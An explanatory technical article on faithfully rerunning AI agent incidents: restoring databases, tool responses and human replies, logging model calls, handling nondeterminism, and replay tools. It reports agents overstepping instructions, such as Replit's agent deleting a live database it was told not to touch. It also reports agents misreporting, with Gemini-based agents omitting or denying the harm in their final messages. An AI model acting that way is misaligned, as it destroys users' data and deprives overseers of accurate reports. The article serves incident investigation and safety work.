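# Reconstructing External World State for Faithful Reruns of AI Agent Incidents

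## Why investigators rerun an incident and what they need for it

Reconstructing external world state means restoring the databases, files, web pages, outside services and human replies that an AI agent encountered during an incident. Investigators can then run the agent again from the same situation to find out why it caused harm. Engineers do something similar when they replay a software crash, but replaying an agent incident is harder because a language model's output can vary between runs and the agent's environment keeps changing after the harm.

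Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, counted 199 incidents that an agent's own action caused, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Of the 72 that did harm outside tests and demonstrations, 62 involved no attacker. In such cases the cause lies somewhere in the model, its instructions, its permissions and the material it read.

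### The agent loop and the trajectory

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It cannot delete anything by itself. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, an agent is software that lets a language model choose its own tool calls and respond to what comes back. A tool may run a command, query a database, fetch a web page or send a message. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, passes text and tool calls back and forth.

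Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the process as a loop. The scaffolding assembles a text from the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material and the list of available tools. The model generates an output from that text. The scaffolding parses the output into an action, say a database query, and a tool carries it out. The result goes into the conversation, and the next round begins. For round *r* they write the result as

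O_r = ℰ(A_r ; E_r)

where A_r is the action, E_r the state of the environment at that moment, and ℰ the rule by which the environment responds. The same query can therefore return different rows on different days.

A trajectory is the ordered record of this loop. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes it as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

with s₀ for the starting state, each a for an action, each o for the result that came back, and y for a score of the outcome. An investigator with a complete trajectory can follow what the agent did and what it had in front of it at every step.

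### An invented case

In an invented incident, an online shop gives an agent the task of removing inactive accounts. The agent reads the accounts table in the shop's database and a file with the retention policy, which sets how long the shop keeps customer data. To find out who still pays, it opens the help page of the shop's billing provider and then queries the provider's API. The provider is having an outage, during which the API returns "inactive" for paying customers. The agent asks a manager whether to proceed, and the manager answers "fine, go ahead". At step 40, the agent deletes 4,000 accounts, including some that belong to paying customers.

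Several explanations fit. The API returned false data, the manager approved without looking, and the policy may be loosely worded. The agent may also delete on thin evidence regardless of what anyone tells it. Ezell and colleagues would sort these explanations into contextual factors (the task, tools and information the agent worked with), system factors (training, standing instructions and scaffolding) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent took in information or made decisions). Each resulting hypothesis calls for a different repair, and the shop needs to know which one to pay for.

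### What a rerun adds to the transcript

All of these possible causes appear in the same transcript, so it is hard to tell from reading it which one led to the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The decision itself is also hard to locate. Shah points out that a model usually doesn't decide on a harmful action at the step where it executes it; the deletion at step 40 may only carry out a plan that the model settled on much earlier. He cites a best accuracy of about 14% for language models asked to identify the decisive step in failed runs. That figure comes from a 2025 benchmark, and newer models may well do better, but they would still have only one run to examine.

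Asking the agent does not help much either. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

A rerun lets investigators find out whether the harm recurs and whether it goes away when they change one suspected cause. Wang and colleagues built 108 offline replications of reported incidents and paired nearly all of them with a control meant to lack only the hazard, the part of the surroundings that the report blames. The quantity they estimate for each model is a difference between two probabilities:

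Pr[harm | hazard present] − Pr[harm | hazard removed]

In a replication of the Replit case, the project's tests ran against the live database, while in the control they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the live-database sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all replications, the five models tested caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

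These replications start from public reports and use current models, so they show that a named cause can produce the harm. Investigators need the original situation to determine whether it did so in the original run. Twelve of the replications did not reproduce the harm with any model, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step.

Reruns can also distinguish an agent that did not know its action was harmful from one that had the information and went ahead. The shop's agent might have taken "inactive" at face value and would have stopped if it had known about the outage, or it might have deleted the accounts even though a page it had read mentioned the outage. The transcripts of these two cases may differ by a single line that the agent never comments on. Wang and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of them, a tool result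 had displayed the hazard before the harm, but the agent's own text did not name the hazard beforehand in any of the 164. When the text does not mention the hazard, a reader cannot tell whether the agent overlooked it or disregarded it.

So they cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the context unchanged and five times under each of several single edits. One edit added a warning about the hazard to a tool result. In 53 sessions, the warning at least halved the rate of harm whether it was in the first tool result or the last, and a neutral note of equal length did not. They class these sessions as "never saw the hazard". In 42 sessions, the model repeated the harm at least four times out of five and no edit halved the rate, not even a warning directly before the step. They class these as "saw the hazard, acted anyway",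 and 37 of the 42 came from two of the five models. The second label claims slightly too much, because the reruns show that the information made little difference once the experimenters supplied it, but not that the model had registered it in the original session. This hardly matters for the choice of repair. A warning would protect the shop from the first kind of agent, and the second kind should not have permission to delete accounts.

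### What has to be put back

Suppose the shop's engineers start the agent again today with the same instruction. The 4,000 accounts are missing from the table, or a backup has restored them without the latest changes. Someone has rewritten the retention policy. The outage is over, so the API returns "active" for paying customers, and the provider may have revised its help page. The manager no longer answers "fine, go ahead". If the agent deletes no paying customers' accounts this time, the engineers can't tell whether it acted on false data last time or is reckless and happened to get correct data this time. If it does delete them, the shop has a second incident to explain, with different inputs. Hydari and Iqbal state the general rule that when an agent depends on live databases, outside services or human responses, a repeated run is not the same experiment unless someone holds those inputs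 fixed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish between what the agent has read, the state of its environment and the state of the running programs, and an investigator has to restore all three.

Agent-visible history is the exact text that the model received before a given step. It can be much shorter than the full log, since scaffolding often summarises or drops old material when a conversation grows long. Wang and colleagues mention an email assistant whose user had told it only to suggest deletions. A summary dropped that instruction, and the assistant then deleted more than 200 emails. An investigator who gave the model the full log would restore the missing instruction, whose loss mattered to the incident.

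External world state is everything outside the model and its context that the agent can read or change. In the shop, this means the accounts table, the policy file, the help page, the API as it behaved during the outage, and the manager.

Process state is what running programs hold in memory, such as open connections, cached data and the position of a random-number generator. If the agent's program cached the API's answers at step 12, the original agent used those cached answers at step 30, but a rerun from step 30 with an empty cache would query the API again. Copying files does not capture any of this state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copies of an environment with identical files could behave differently until the position of the random-number generator was also restored.

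The restored environment has to match the recorded history. If the history contains a query that found thousands of inactive accounts but the restored table has none, the model faces a contradiction that the original agent did not, and investigators may mistake its reaction for a cause of the incident. Investigators also need the same model, with the same settings and tools. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and to provide them on request.

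### Replay and rerun

In a replay, investigators feed the recorded model outputs and tool results back in order, so the model makes no new decisions. In a rerun, they restore the situation and let the model decide again. A replay can check that the record is complete and return the scaffolding to a chosen step. It cannot explain the model's decisions because, as Wang and colleagues write, rerunning the recorded commands tests only the commands.

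*ReplayRCA* (2026) first replays recorded actions and then lets the agent continue on its own. Starting from the initial state of a simulated environment, the software re-executes every action in the prefix, the part of the trajectory before the step under study, and compares each new result with the recorded one, byte for byte. The experimenters then replace one action, and the same agent continues from there. For comparison, they repeat the procedure with the agent's original action left in place, because restoring the environment and restarting the agent could by themselves change the outcome.

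The method relies on an environment that always responds in the same way to the same actions, and a billing provider in an outage does not. Recordings also cannot supply every response a rerun may need. Once a rerun diverges from the original, the agent may look up a customer whom the original agent never looked up, and the trajectory contains no response to that query. A rerun, unlike a replay, therefore needs an environment that can respond to queries the original agent never made.

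### Why the same start can end differently

Even a perfect restoration will not make a model repeat itself reliably. At each token the model computes a score z for every candidate, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible moves, which they treat as single tokens. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. The program then picks a move at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869.

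A single sampled token can change the rest of an agent's run. A database query for accounts with the status "active" differs by a few tokens from one for "active" or "pending", and in the shop that difference could determine who loses an account. The rows the query returns then enter the agent's history and affect every later step.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the program always takes the highest-scoring token, but small numerical differences in the scores remain. Computers round after each addition, so the order of adding matters: in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Rounding alone does not produce variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates that a graphics processor repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data returns identical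 bits every time. According to a passage from the post quoted by Willison (2025), the main reason for the variation is that the load on the server changes, and with it the number of requests processed together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the processor's routines choose their order of addition according to the size of that batch. A request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on what other users send at the same moment. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last bit can change which one scores higher, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

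Shah observed that a model running on the investigator's own machine can repeat its output exactly when it handles one request at a time from a fixed random seed. Exact repetition may be impossible with a hosted model; Pakhomov and Nijkamp got none in a handful of attempts. They therefore distinguish exact replay from distributional equality, which requires only that the restored situation produce the same distribution of outcomes as the original would.

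Investigators then have to run the agent many times and report a rate. If the shop's agent deletes the accounts in 30% of reruns, a single rerun has a 70% chance of ending harmlessly, and three in a row will do so about one time in three. Wang and colleagues calculate that the true rate could still be as high as about 20% after 15 runs without harm, and 11% after 30. A low rate may mean that the original harm was bad luck. In 14 of their 208 harmful sessions, the same model mostly chose differently at the same step. A low rate may also mean that the restoration left out whatever pushed the agent towards the deletion, and investigators cannot distinguish the two explanations from the rate alone.

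## Deciding what the rerun must restore

Nobody can restore everything an agent might have touched, and most questions about an incident don't require it. The first task is to write down the causal question, because it determines what has to stay the same between the original run and the rerun. "Why did the agent delete the accounts?" is too vague to determine this. "Did the API's false answers cause the deletion?" is better, but it doesn't specify what would have happened in place of the false answers. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) calls this alternative the counterfactual foil and points out that a causal question becomes precise only when someone specifies it. During the outage, the billing provider's API could have returned correct data or an error message. Using correct data as the foil tests whether the false data mattered, while using an error message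 tests whether the shop would have been safe if the provider had reported its failure. The two foils require different stubs (stand-ins that answer in place of the real service), so investigators have to choose the foil before they build the stub.

Ezell and colleagues pair each suspected cause with the information that would test it. In the shop case, investigators need the API's responses to test the outage hypothesis, and the policy file as it read that day to test the hypothesis about the loosely worded policy.

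A requirement that is too weak can produce a convincing but false explanation. *Debug Determinism* (Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues, 2011) compared tools for replaying crashes of ordinary software. Some tools guaranteed only that the replay would end in the same failure. In the paper's example, a server loses messages because of a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the accidental timing of operations. A tool with this weak guarantee may produce a run in which network congestion causes the loss instead, so the developer concludes that there is nothing to fix and leaves the bug in place. A rerun of the shop's agent can mislead in the same way if it deletes paying customers because the restored table contains outdated payment dates.

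Zamfir and colleagues therefore require a replay to reproduce both the failure and its root cause. They concede that nobody knows the root cause in advance. The best investigators can do is restore enough state to test every hypothesis on their list fairly, including the ones they consider unlikely.

### Four questions and what they require

| Question | Procedure | What to restore or hold fixed | Form of the answer |
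|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | Replay the record up to the harmful act | The agent-visible history and every recorded response | The exact text at each step |
| Which step mattered? | Return to a step, let the model choose again and continue; repeat for other steps | History, world state and process state before each tested step, and whatever the agent may read afterwards | A rate of harm for each step |
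| Did a given input cause the act? | Rerun with the original input and with the foil | Everything except the input and its consequences | The difference between two rates of harm |
| Would the harm recur in the same situation? | Rerun the whole task many times with nothing changed | The starting state, everything within the agent's reach, and the way services and people responded | One rate of harm |

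Investigators can answer only the first question from the record alone. For the second, Shah keeps all actions before a chosen step unchanged, then repeatedly has the model choose that step again and continue the run. Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter because the model got another chance at the crucial decision. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still changes the rate of harm by more than chance would explain. If a new choice at step 25 often saves the shop's accounts and a new choice at any later step almost never does, the agent committed itself at step 25. To find that step, investigators need the state of the shop at many steps, not just at step 39.

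*ReplayRCA* gives credit for any single replacement action that rescues the run, and notes that this action can come at a different step from the earliest cause. For example, a last-minute check of the provider's status page might save the accounts even though the agent made its mistake at step 12, when it first queried the API.

In the third question, the words "and its consequences" include changes the agent made to the world because of the outage. Suppose the shop's agent, after reading the API's answers at step 12, had marked the 4,000 accounts as inactive in the database. If investigators restart at step 39, change the API's answers in the history to "active" and leave the marks in place, the agent gets a history and a database that correct answers would never have produced together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that editing the history while holding the world fixed measures a controlled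 direct effect, which is the effect of what the agent is shown, given the world as it actually became. The total effect of the outage also includes the effect of the marks. To measure it, investigators have to restart before step 12 with a stub that returns "active", or change the history and the database together.

On the fourth question, *ReplayRCA* gives some idea of how often failures recur. It took 124 failed runs by small models in a simulated retailer's back office and attempted each task twice more from the start. In 78 cases, the agent failed at least two of its three attempts. The study then restarted each of these 78 runs five times from just before the first irreversible action, leaving that action unchanged, and 62 of them recovered at most once. So half of the original failures were stable enough to study one change at a time. Real incidents may be less stable because their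 surroundings vary more.

### An inventory in three classes

With the question settled, investigators can list the external world state and sort it by its relation to the original run.

| Class | Items in the shop | What the rerun needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read before the harmful act | Account rows that the queries returned, the policy file, the help page, the API's answers, the manager's "fine, go ahead" | The recorded content |
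| Readable if the agent had acted differently | Other rows and tables open to the agent's login, the provider's status page, the API's answers about other customers, the manager's reply to a more specific question | A working copy, or a stub that responds as the original would have |
| Out of reach | The payroll system, the provider's internal records | Nothing |

The trajectory supplies most of the first class, but tools also read things that never appear in it. A query for accounts "inactive for twelve months" depends on the database server's clock, so it returns a longer list if the rerun takes place three months later. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) treats a stored response as faithful only if the tool's output depended on the recorded input alone, and it names clocks and databases as the exceptions. Investigators should note what each tool reads.

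Investigators can identify the second class from the agent's permissions by asking what each tool could have returned with other arguments. A single item may belong to two classes. If the agent read 4,000 of a table's 60,000 rows, the other 56,000 are in the second class. Recorded responses cover only the first class. This limit can matter a lot. The manager might have replied very differently if the agent had asked, "The API shows 4,000 inactive accounts, which is twice the usual number; shall I delete them?", and the shop has no record of such a reply.

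The investigators can put the provider's internal records in the third class, and leave them out of the rerun, only if the stub behaves as the API did during the outage. The agent could not open those records, but they determined what the API returned. The investigators also have to consider what the agent can change, because a rerun that reaches step 40 will try to delete accounts again and must do so in a copy.

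### How soon a rerun leaves the record

For an agent with web access, the second class can be enormous. How much of it a rerun will use depends on how quickly the agent departs from its recorded path. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured this departure for a related problem, the evaluation of routers, which are programs that choose a cheaper or a stronger model for each step of a task. Developers who use routers often evaluate them on logged outputs, which assumes that the rest of the logged run would still have happened after a switch of model.

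Gonuguntla had an agent work on programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection, using one of two models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters. The experiment branched each run at 30% and at 70% of its length. At each branch point, the software started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the task's computer), reran the recorded commands and gave the model the recorded history. The other model then took over in one arm, while the same model continued in the control arm. There were about 900 runs in total, all at temperature zero.

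After an early switch to the larger model, 73.9% of the branches diverged from the original run at the first action, compared with 35.2% of the controls. After an early switch to the smaller model, 76.7% of the branches did, compared with 5.6% of the controls. With early switches, only 3% to 8% of the logged steps after the switch came before the first divergence. A test based on the log would have judged the other 92% to 97% of decisions against states that never occurred in the branch. With late switches, 34% to 39% of the logged steps after the switch were still valid.

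These figures concern changes of model, and incident investigators normally keep the model the same. The control arms, in which nothing was changed, are closer to their situation. Even there, the smaller model eventually left the recorded path in 95.5% of early branches and the larger one in 53.3%. On average, 27% of the later steps remained valid for the smaller model and 74% for the larger. Gonuguntla links the gap between the two models to the compressed number formats in which the server ran them, so investigators would have to measure how often their own system leaves the path. An edited input, such as correct data from the API, will presumably push the agent off the path sooner, but the experiment did not test that.

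The figures probably overstate how often a rerun needs information that the log lacks. Gonuguntla compared commands character by character and counted every step after the first difference as invalid, even if the agent had only written the same request differently. The tasks ran in self-contained containers, which made the prefix easy to rebuild. All but one of the 11,702 repeated commands ended with the recorded return code, which shows whether a command succeeded but not what it printed. A prefix that includes calls to a billing provider would be harder to rebuild.

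In incident reruns, investigators need the second class of items even for a placebo rerun, in which they change nothing. They will need fewer of these items if they restart close to the harmful act, because late branches stayed on the original path longer. However, a late restart cannot test a decision the agent had already made by that point.

### One path or a distribution of outcomes

None of the 359 control branches changed whether the agent solved its problem, although most of them took a different path. This is weak evidence of stability because the models solved at most 3% of the problems, but it shows that repeating a path and repeating an outcome are separate requirements. A rerun can aim for path-level reproduction, which repeats the original run exactly, or distribution-level reproduction, which only has to match how often each outcome occurs.

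Investigators need the exact path when they are examining the ordinary code around the model. If they suspect that the scaffolding dropped an instruction or misread a tool call, they can replay the recorded outputs and watch how the code handles them. To find out whether an input makes harm more likely, they need the distribution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for repeated continuations alongside a matching control. They also ask investigators to report a replay certificate, a measured rate at which the restored state behaves like the original.

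Lawyers and insurers tend to ask whether the false data caused this particular deletion. Dawid and colleagues show how little one can learn about a single case from the rates. In their example, 30% of people with a headache recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann, who has a headache, needs only these figures to decide whether to take aspirin, but she can't work out from them afterwards whether it cured her.

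Suppose the shop's agent deletes the accounts in 30% of reruns with the false data and in 12% with correct data. Out of every 100 runs with false data, 30 end in deletion. At most 12 of these would have ended that way with correct data too, so at least 18 of the 30 owe the harm to the API, and possibly all of them do. The general lower bound is

PC ≥ 1 − 1/RR

where PC is the probability that the input caused the harm in a case where both occurred, and RR is the first rate divided by the second. Here RR is 2.5, and PC lies anywhere between 60% and 100%. More reruns would make the two rates more precise without narrowing this range. The calculation also assumes that the reruns are a fair sample of what could have happened in the original situation, which is only as true as the restoration is good. Even a high PC makes the false data a cause rather than the cause. The manager's approval could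 score just as high, and Dawid and colleagues see nothing wrong with such probabilities adding up to more than 100%.

To narrow the range, one would have to rerun the same episode with the same random draws and only the input changed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this for single texts. Their method treats sampling as a competition in which every candidate token receives its score plus a random number, and the highest total wins:

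chosen token = argmax_i (z_i + U_i)

If the random numbers U follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is selected with exactly the probability the model assigns it at a temperature of 1. The method infers random numbers that could have produced a finished text, then changes the model and generates the text again with the same numbers.

The result depends on an assumption about how the randomness works. Suppose the agent's decision depends on one random number between 0 and 1. With false data, it deletes if the number is below 0.30. With correct data, it might delete if the number is below 0.12, in which case 60% of the original deletions are due to the API. Or it might delete if the number is above 0.88, in which case all of them are. Both rules give deletion rates of 30% with false data and 12% with correct data, so no number of reruns can distinguish them. An investigator who runs the model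 locally and knows its sampling program could use the real rule, but Shah observes that random draws are hard to match between runs once their contexts diverge. For most incidents, investigators should promise only a difference in rates, and give a range for the probability that the API caused a particular deletion.

### What counts as the same behaviour

A rerun can hold the outside world fixed or let it respond as it does today. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, calls the second a live rerun. In a controlled replay, the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or a rule for how the tools respond, but the model still makes new decisions. Khatchadourian adds that a controlled replay needs a rule for calls with no recorded answer. Answering the last three questions in the table above requires a controlled replay. The shop could use a live rerun, with the deletion tool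 disabled, to find out whether its agent is dangerous this week.

The investigators also have to decide how closely two runs must agree to count as the same. Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels of comparison: the final decision, the set of tools used, the order of the tool calls, the calls with their arguments, and the calls with both arguments and results. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, handled 50 invented data problems three times each. All three decisions agreed in 84% of the cases, but the order of tool calls agreed in only 26%. For a record with a negative trade price, the agent decided on "quarantine" every time but called the tool for alerting a human only in the first run.

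Some of the agreement on the decision may be an artefact of the program, which filled in "quarantine" when it could not find a valid decision in the model's output. The logs do not show where this happened. Agreement also depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all agree, but only a 43% chance that eight will. Systems can be compared on this measure only if they had the same number of runs.

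Comparing only the order of tool calls would be too coarse for the shop. An agent that deletes 4,000 accounts and one that deletes only the 300 that are really inactive may call the same tools in the same order, with different arguments. Khatchadourian could not compare arguments or results because the logs did not consistently contain them.

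## Logging a run so that it can be rerun

Investigators can only compare, replay or restore what someone recorded while the agent was running. A backup can sometimes replace a lost database, and a web archive can sometimes replace a lost page. But no archive holds the text that the shop's agent received at step 40, or the responses the billing provider's API returned during the outage. The shop has to record these as they arrive, before it knows there will be an incident to investigate.

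### What the log must hold

The agent's program should record its interactions with anything outside itself, mainly its calls to models and tools. For each interaction, it should store the request and response together, with enough detail about the circumstances to repeat the call.

| Item | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact request to the model, after any shortening or summarising | This is the agent-visible history. The full conversation may contain instructions that the model no longer had. |
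| The model's version and settings, such as temperature, random seed and maximum output length | Each of them affects how likely the model is to choose a given action. |
| The tool definitions sent with the request | Names, descriptions and argument formats are part of the model's input, and a reworded description can change which tool the model picks. |
| Full tool results, including errors, timeouts and retries | The agent reacted to these. A log of successful calls alone makes an outage look like a normal day. |
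| The order and timing of all calls | When calls overlap, the order can decide what the agent read first. Times also show which version of a page or table was current. |
| Versions of the code and its configuration | The scaffolding decides what to drop from the history, what to cache and when to retry. |
| The tool's state before and after the call | Investigators can check a restored database against it. |

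The name used to request a hosted model may not identify the version that ran. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, requested "deepseek-v4-flash" throughout their experiments. They caution that this name describes only their request, because their records did not confirm which company served the model or which revision was running. An operator should therefore store whatever the server returns about the model, along with the requested name.

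Ezell and colleagues want records from every component that handles text, including filters, parsing code and any second model that checks the first one's output. They also ask for information about tools that may never appear in the model's input, such as how the agent obtained its login and what the tool had stored about the user. For example, screenshots from an agent's browser may not show that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. They suggest linking to an archived version of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident.

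A record of the shop's first call to the billing API, at step 12, could look like this, cut down to two customers:

```
{
  "position": 12,
  "boundary": "billing_status[1]",
  "started_at": "2026-07-11T09:14:03.218Z",
  "code_version": "shop-agent a41f9c2",
  "tool_version": "billing-client 3.2.1",
  "request": {"customers": ["C-1041", "C-1042"], "fields": ["status"]},
  "served_from": "provider",
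  "attempts": [
    {"duration_ms": 5000, "error": "timeout"},
    {"duration_ms": 3412, "http_status": 200,
     "body": {"C-1041": "inactive", "C-1042": "inactive"}}
  ],
  "returned_to_model": "C-1041: inactive; C-1042: inactive"
}
```

The first attempt timed out after five seconds, and the program tried again without passing the error on. Only the last field reached the model. If the shop had logged that field alone, investigators would not see the outage. They might conclude that the agent had received a warning and ignored it if the shop had logged only the exchange with the provider. The "served_from" field is useful at step 30, where the same answers came from the program's cache.

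Records of model calls look similar but take up far more space, because each request repeats the history so far. If every step adds *k* tokens, the requests of an *n*-step run contain

k · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. For 40 steps of 1,500 tokens each, that is 1.23 million tokens, although the last request contains only 60,000. An operator can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once and keeping, for every request, an ordered list of the messages in it. A summary that replaces older messages counts as a new message.

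### Chronicle: replaying some boundaries and running others live

Chronicle, software by Chawla and Koul, uses boundary records to test changes to an agent's code. A developer marks each boundary with a one-line annotation. Whenever the program calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step at a marked point, Chronicle saves the input, the output, and details such as the model version. It labels each record with the boundary's name and a running count for that name, so the shop's second call to the billing API becomes "billing_status[2]".

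In a full replay, every boundary crossing returns its recorded output, and only the ordinary code between crossings runs again. In what Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay, the developer picks some crossings to run live with new code, while the others return their recorded outputs. The shop's engineers could add a limit to the deletion tool, replay the model's recorded decision to delete 4,000 accounts, and see whether the limit blocks it. They would have to run the tool on a copy of the database, because running it live could delete real accounts.

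Chawla and Koul tested this on six small incidents they had built. In each, a model call leads to an unsafe tool call, and a second model call follows. In one, the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for about $1,000. In all six cases, the test failed with the original tool and passed both with a guarded version and after a harmless rewording. A comparison test that replayed every boundary failed on all three versions because it never ran the tool's code.

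They then made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing one comparison sign with another. The cut-point tests caught 51 of the altered versions. Another 110 behaved exactly like the unaltered tools on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action. A recorded incident tests a repair on a single input, so a limit that stops the deletion of 4,000 accounts might still allow the deletion of 400 paying customers' accounts.

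Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of the 300 milliseconds that Chawla and Koul assumed a model call takes. They also timed 50 real calls to a small model on a laptop with recording on and 50 with it off. The average difference was 91 milliseconds, with a 95% confidence interval from −59 to +241, so any real delay was too small to detect. Storage grew by at most 1.44 kilobytes per crossing, but that figure comes from three-step agents with hardly any history.

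Fixed code replaced the model in all six incidents. Twenty repetitions of the full replay produced no divergence, which confirms that Chronicle returns records correctly but provides no evidence about how often a real model would repeat a failure.

An investigator who wants the model to make its decisions again would find several gaps in Chronicle. It stops with an error if the agent calls a recorded tool more or fewer times than before, but the check that Chawla and Koul describe counts calls by name and doesn't compare their arguments. An agent that asked about customer C-2000 in its third call could therefore receive the recorded answer about C-1043. Chronicle also cannot yet re-raise a recorded exception at a replayed boundary, so it could not reproduce an API timeout. It does not capture tool calls that run in parallel, and any call that the developer forgot to mark runs live and is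 not checked.

### SymTrace: stopping at the first mismatch

Luan and colleagues built SymTrace for runs in which several agents work together, and it checks more than Chronicle does. It stores each run as a bundle

S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

where T is the task, s₀ the initial state, c the configuration, G a graph of which event depended on which, O the order in which the events occurred, and R the boundary records. SymTrace needs O as well as G because the graph often permits several orders. If two agents query different tools at the same time, neither query depends on the other, but the original run still had one of them finish first.

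A replay then proceeds in four steps:

1. SymTrace restarts the agents' program with the stored task, initial state and configuration.
2. Each time the program makes a model or tool call, SymTrace compares the call's position and content with the next record, ignoring differences in formatting.
3. If they match, the program receives the recorded result. If they don't, SymTrace stops and reports the divergence, and it does not search further ahead for a record that fits.
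4. At a step chosen in advance, SymTrace stops supplying records and lets models and tools run live, with an added instruction if the experimenter wants one.

The third step prevents an investigator from unknowingly rerunning the wrong history. Suppose the shop had updated its scaffolding since the incident and the new version summarised the conversation differently at step 20. SymTrace would halt there, but a tool that only counted calls would return the old response to the new request.

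To test the method, Luan and colleagues gave three multi-agent systems 200 web tasks, such as finding information or changing an entry on a site. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Human annotators marked the earliest step in each failed run at which someone could have corrected the error. SymTrace replayed each run up to that step and then let it continue live, three times per failure. For comparison, the researchers restarted each task from the beginning three times. A language model then judged whether each new run had failed in the same way as the original.

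The same failure occurred in 80.78% of the replays and 67.97% of the plain reruns. With replay, 52.43% of the failures recurred in all three attempts, compared with 41.42% without it. Replay helps, but about a fifth of the replays did not reproduce the failure, even though all 6,159 replayed events matched their originals.

SymTrace's main limitation is that it holds nothing fixed once the run goes live. In 381 of the 536 cases, the marked step came so early that the replay reused only two or three recorded events and ran almost everything else live. In these cases, replay reproduced the failure 9.80 percentage points more often than a plain rerun did. The advantage rose to 17.76 points with four to eight reused events and to 25.69 points with nine or more.

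The model and the outside world both varied in the live part. In one case, three replays with identical histories produced three different unsupported answers without making any tool calls in between, so only the model can have caused the difference. In another, Wikipedia's API had answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed one with status code 429 (too many requests). A stub could have prevented the second discrepancy, but not the first.

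The judging model may have mislabelled some reproductions as different failures. Luan and colleagues checked 72 of its verdicts and found five clear mistakes, all of this kind. They estimate the error rate at 3.30%, so correct judging might raise the reproduction rate by about three percentage points.

Another possible cause is that replaying a tool's recorded response does not repeat the changes the tool made. If the shop's agent had marked accounts as inactive earlier in the run, a replay would return the recorded success message without marking them, and the table would contradict the agent's history. Luan and colleagues recommend safely repeating such changes or restoring them from a saved copy. They kept all 536 failures in the test whether or not this had been done, and 70 of the 200 tasks involved changes, so part of the missing fifth could come from incomplete restoration. The experiment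 does not separate that part from ordinary variation in the model.

### Why a successful rerun does not prove a repair

Plain reruns, with no repair, produced a correct result within three attempts for 6.90% of the failures. The figure was 4.29% after asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer and 3.73% after adding critic-style instructions, so neither kind of feedback did better than plain reruns. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

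One of the correct results was little more than a guess. The agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023, but the pages they retrieved in the original run and the rerun lacked the necessary observations. In the rerun, they still gave the accepted answer of 30%, while acknowledging that they relied on general historical patterns. If the shop rewrote its retention policy, reran the agent once and saw no deletion, it would have similarly weak grounds for believing that the original policy had caused the deletion.

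Luan and colleagues replayed the run up to a suspicious step and added an instruction that named the observed problem. A single attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for a general instruction to check the work, given at a randomly chosen step. Both the step and the wording differed, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### What standards and platforms record by default

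Chronicle and SymTrace are research software, and most operators will rely on the logging that comes with their tools. Many tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request moves through a software system. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lists the name of the responding model and the number of tokens as "Recommended". The messages sent to the model are "Opt-In", so a tool records them only if the operator asks for them. A default trace of the shop's run might therefore show that the request at step 40 contained 60,000 tokens but not include the text of the request.

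The standard is also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI definitions to a separate repository. Operators should test what their installation stores, preferably by trying to rebuild one model request from the log character for character.

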